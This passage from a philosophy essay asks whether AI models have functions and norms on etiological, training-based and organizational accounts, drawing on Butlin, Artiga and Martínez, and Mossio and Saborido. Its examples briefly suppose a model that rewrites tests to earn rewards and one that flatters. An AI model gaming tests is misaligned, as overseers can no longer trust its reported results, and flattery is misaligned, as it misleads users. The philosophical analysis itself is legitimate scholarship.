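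Selection removes programs with the wrong file name but not programs with misspelled comments. A strict etiological theorist could therefore say that the code for saving the file has a function and the misspelled comment has none. But these models had at most about 1.2 million weights, and Hintze judges that it is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large language model to reproduce by teaching offspring, so the functions of commercial models would have to come from training or from the choices labs make.

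The main weakness of the training standard is that cheating can meet it. If rewriting the tests earned rewards, then on Butlin's account the tendency to rewrite them has the function of earning those rewards. A defender can answer that the training procedure has a function too, since Butlin says forms of learning have origins in design or natural selection. Engineers built the procedure to produce models that solve problems. On this view, the training failed at its function when it produced a model that cheats, even though the tendency to cheat fulfils its own. This description is sensible, but it relies on the engineers' intentions to identify what went wrong.

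### Whether the organizational account is historical too

The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Artiga and Martínez use the case of semen to argue that the organizational account is really etiological, and they extend the argument to hearts. Donkey hearts help keep individual donkeys alive, but they also help keep the donkey lineage going, and the lineage produces new hearts. If the lineage determines what semen is for, they see no principled reason why it should not also determine what hearts are for.

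They also point out that the organizational account has to allow for malfunction. A stopped heart contributes nothing at that moment, so its function must depend on something else, such as what it did earlier or what other hearts do. Mossio and Saborido reply that this is a misunderstanding of closure, which describes how parts depend on one another, not the order in which they were made.

The disagreement affects how to judge a newly released model, which has not yet earned any money or written any code for the lab. If its function depends on its own past contributions, it has no function yet, so it cannot malfunction even if it produces only gibberish. If its function comes from its role in the lab, it can malfunction immediately. But the lab has such a role only because earlier models filled it and helped to keep the lab going, which is a historical explanation. Mossio and Saborido could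 answer that the role exists now, in that the lab's other parts depend on a working model, and that the past only explains how the role came about. This answer seems adequate for a lab whose customers and engineers are already waiting for the model, but it is weaker for a new kind of model that nothing depends on yet.

Even if Artiga and Martínez are right, the training and upkeep standards would remain separate, because a model would have two relevant histories. In one, a training run kept the weights that earned rewards. In the other, a lab kept releasing and running models of a certain kind because they helped to sustain the lab. Flattery might have both earned rewards and helped to sustain the lab, while cheating only earned rewards.

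### What partial closure would give a model

No lab is closed by the strict standard, and on the simplest view, an incomplete loop provides no organizational norms. If functions require a self-maintaining system and the lab is not one, then its models have no functions of this kind, however much code they write. The design standard would still apply to them, and so would the training standard if Butlin is right.

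Another answer is that norms grow stronger as closure increases, but the degree of closure is a better measure of the consequences of failure than of the strength of a norm. It is hard to say what a weaker norm would be. If a mechanical pump does half of a patient's pumping, a heart that stops is just as faulty, though less depends on it. Likewise, if a lab covers three-quarters of its spending from customer revenue and the rest from savings, a model that drives customers away does less immediate damage than it would if the lab had no savings, but it fails the same standard.

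Alternatively, norms might apply only to the parts inside the loop. This partly fits the 2009 conditions, which apply to parts one at a time but also require them to belong to a self-maintaining system. In the loop between code and weights, each helps to produce the other and so might have a function, while chips from an outside factory would only be useful, like oxygen. But the code and weights stop maintaining each other once nobody supplies or repairs their chips. If their loop were enough, GCC and Linux would have norms of their own too, which brings back the objection that organizational accounts assign functions too freely.

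The most defensible view combines the first and last of these answers. On this view, there are no organizational norms until some system meets the strict standard, and after that they apply to the parts the system makes but not to the ingredients it takes in. A deployed model could then gain a norm without changing at all. For example, its lab might take over the last factory it depended on, while the model's weights and answers stayed the same. A spare valve can gain a function in a similar way when someone installs it, but this would be a very strange way to gain interests, because nothing would have begun to go better or worse for the model.
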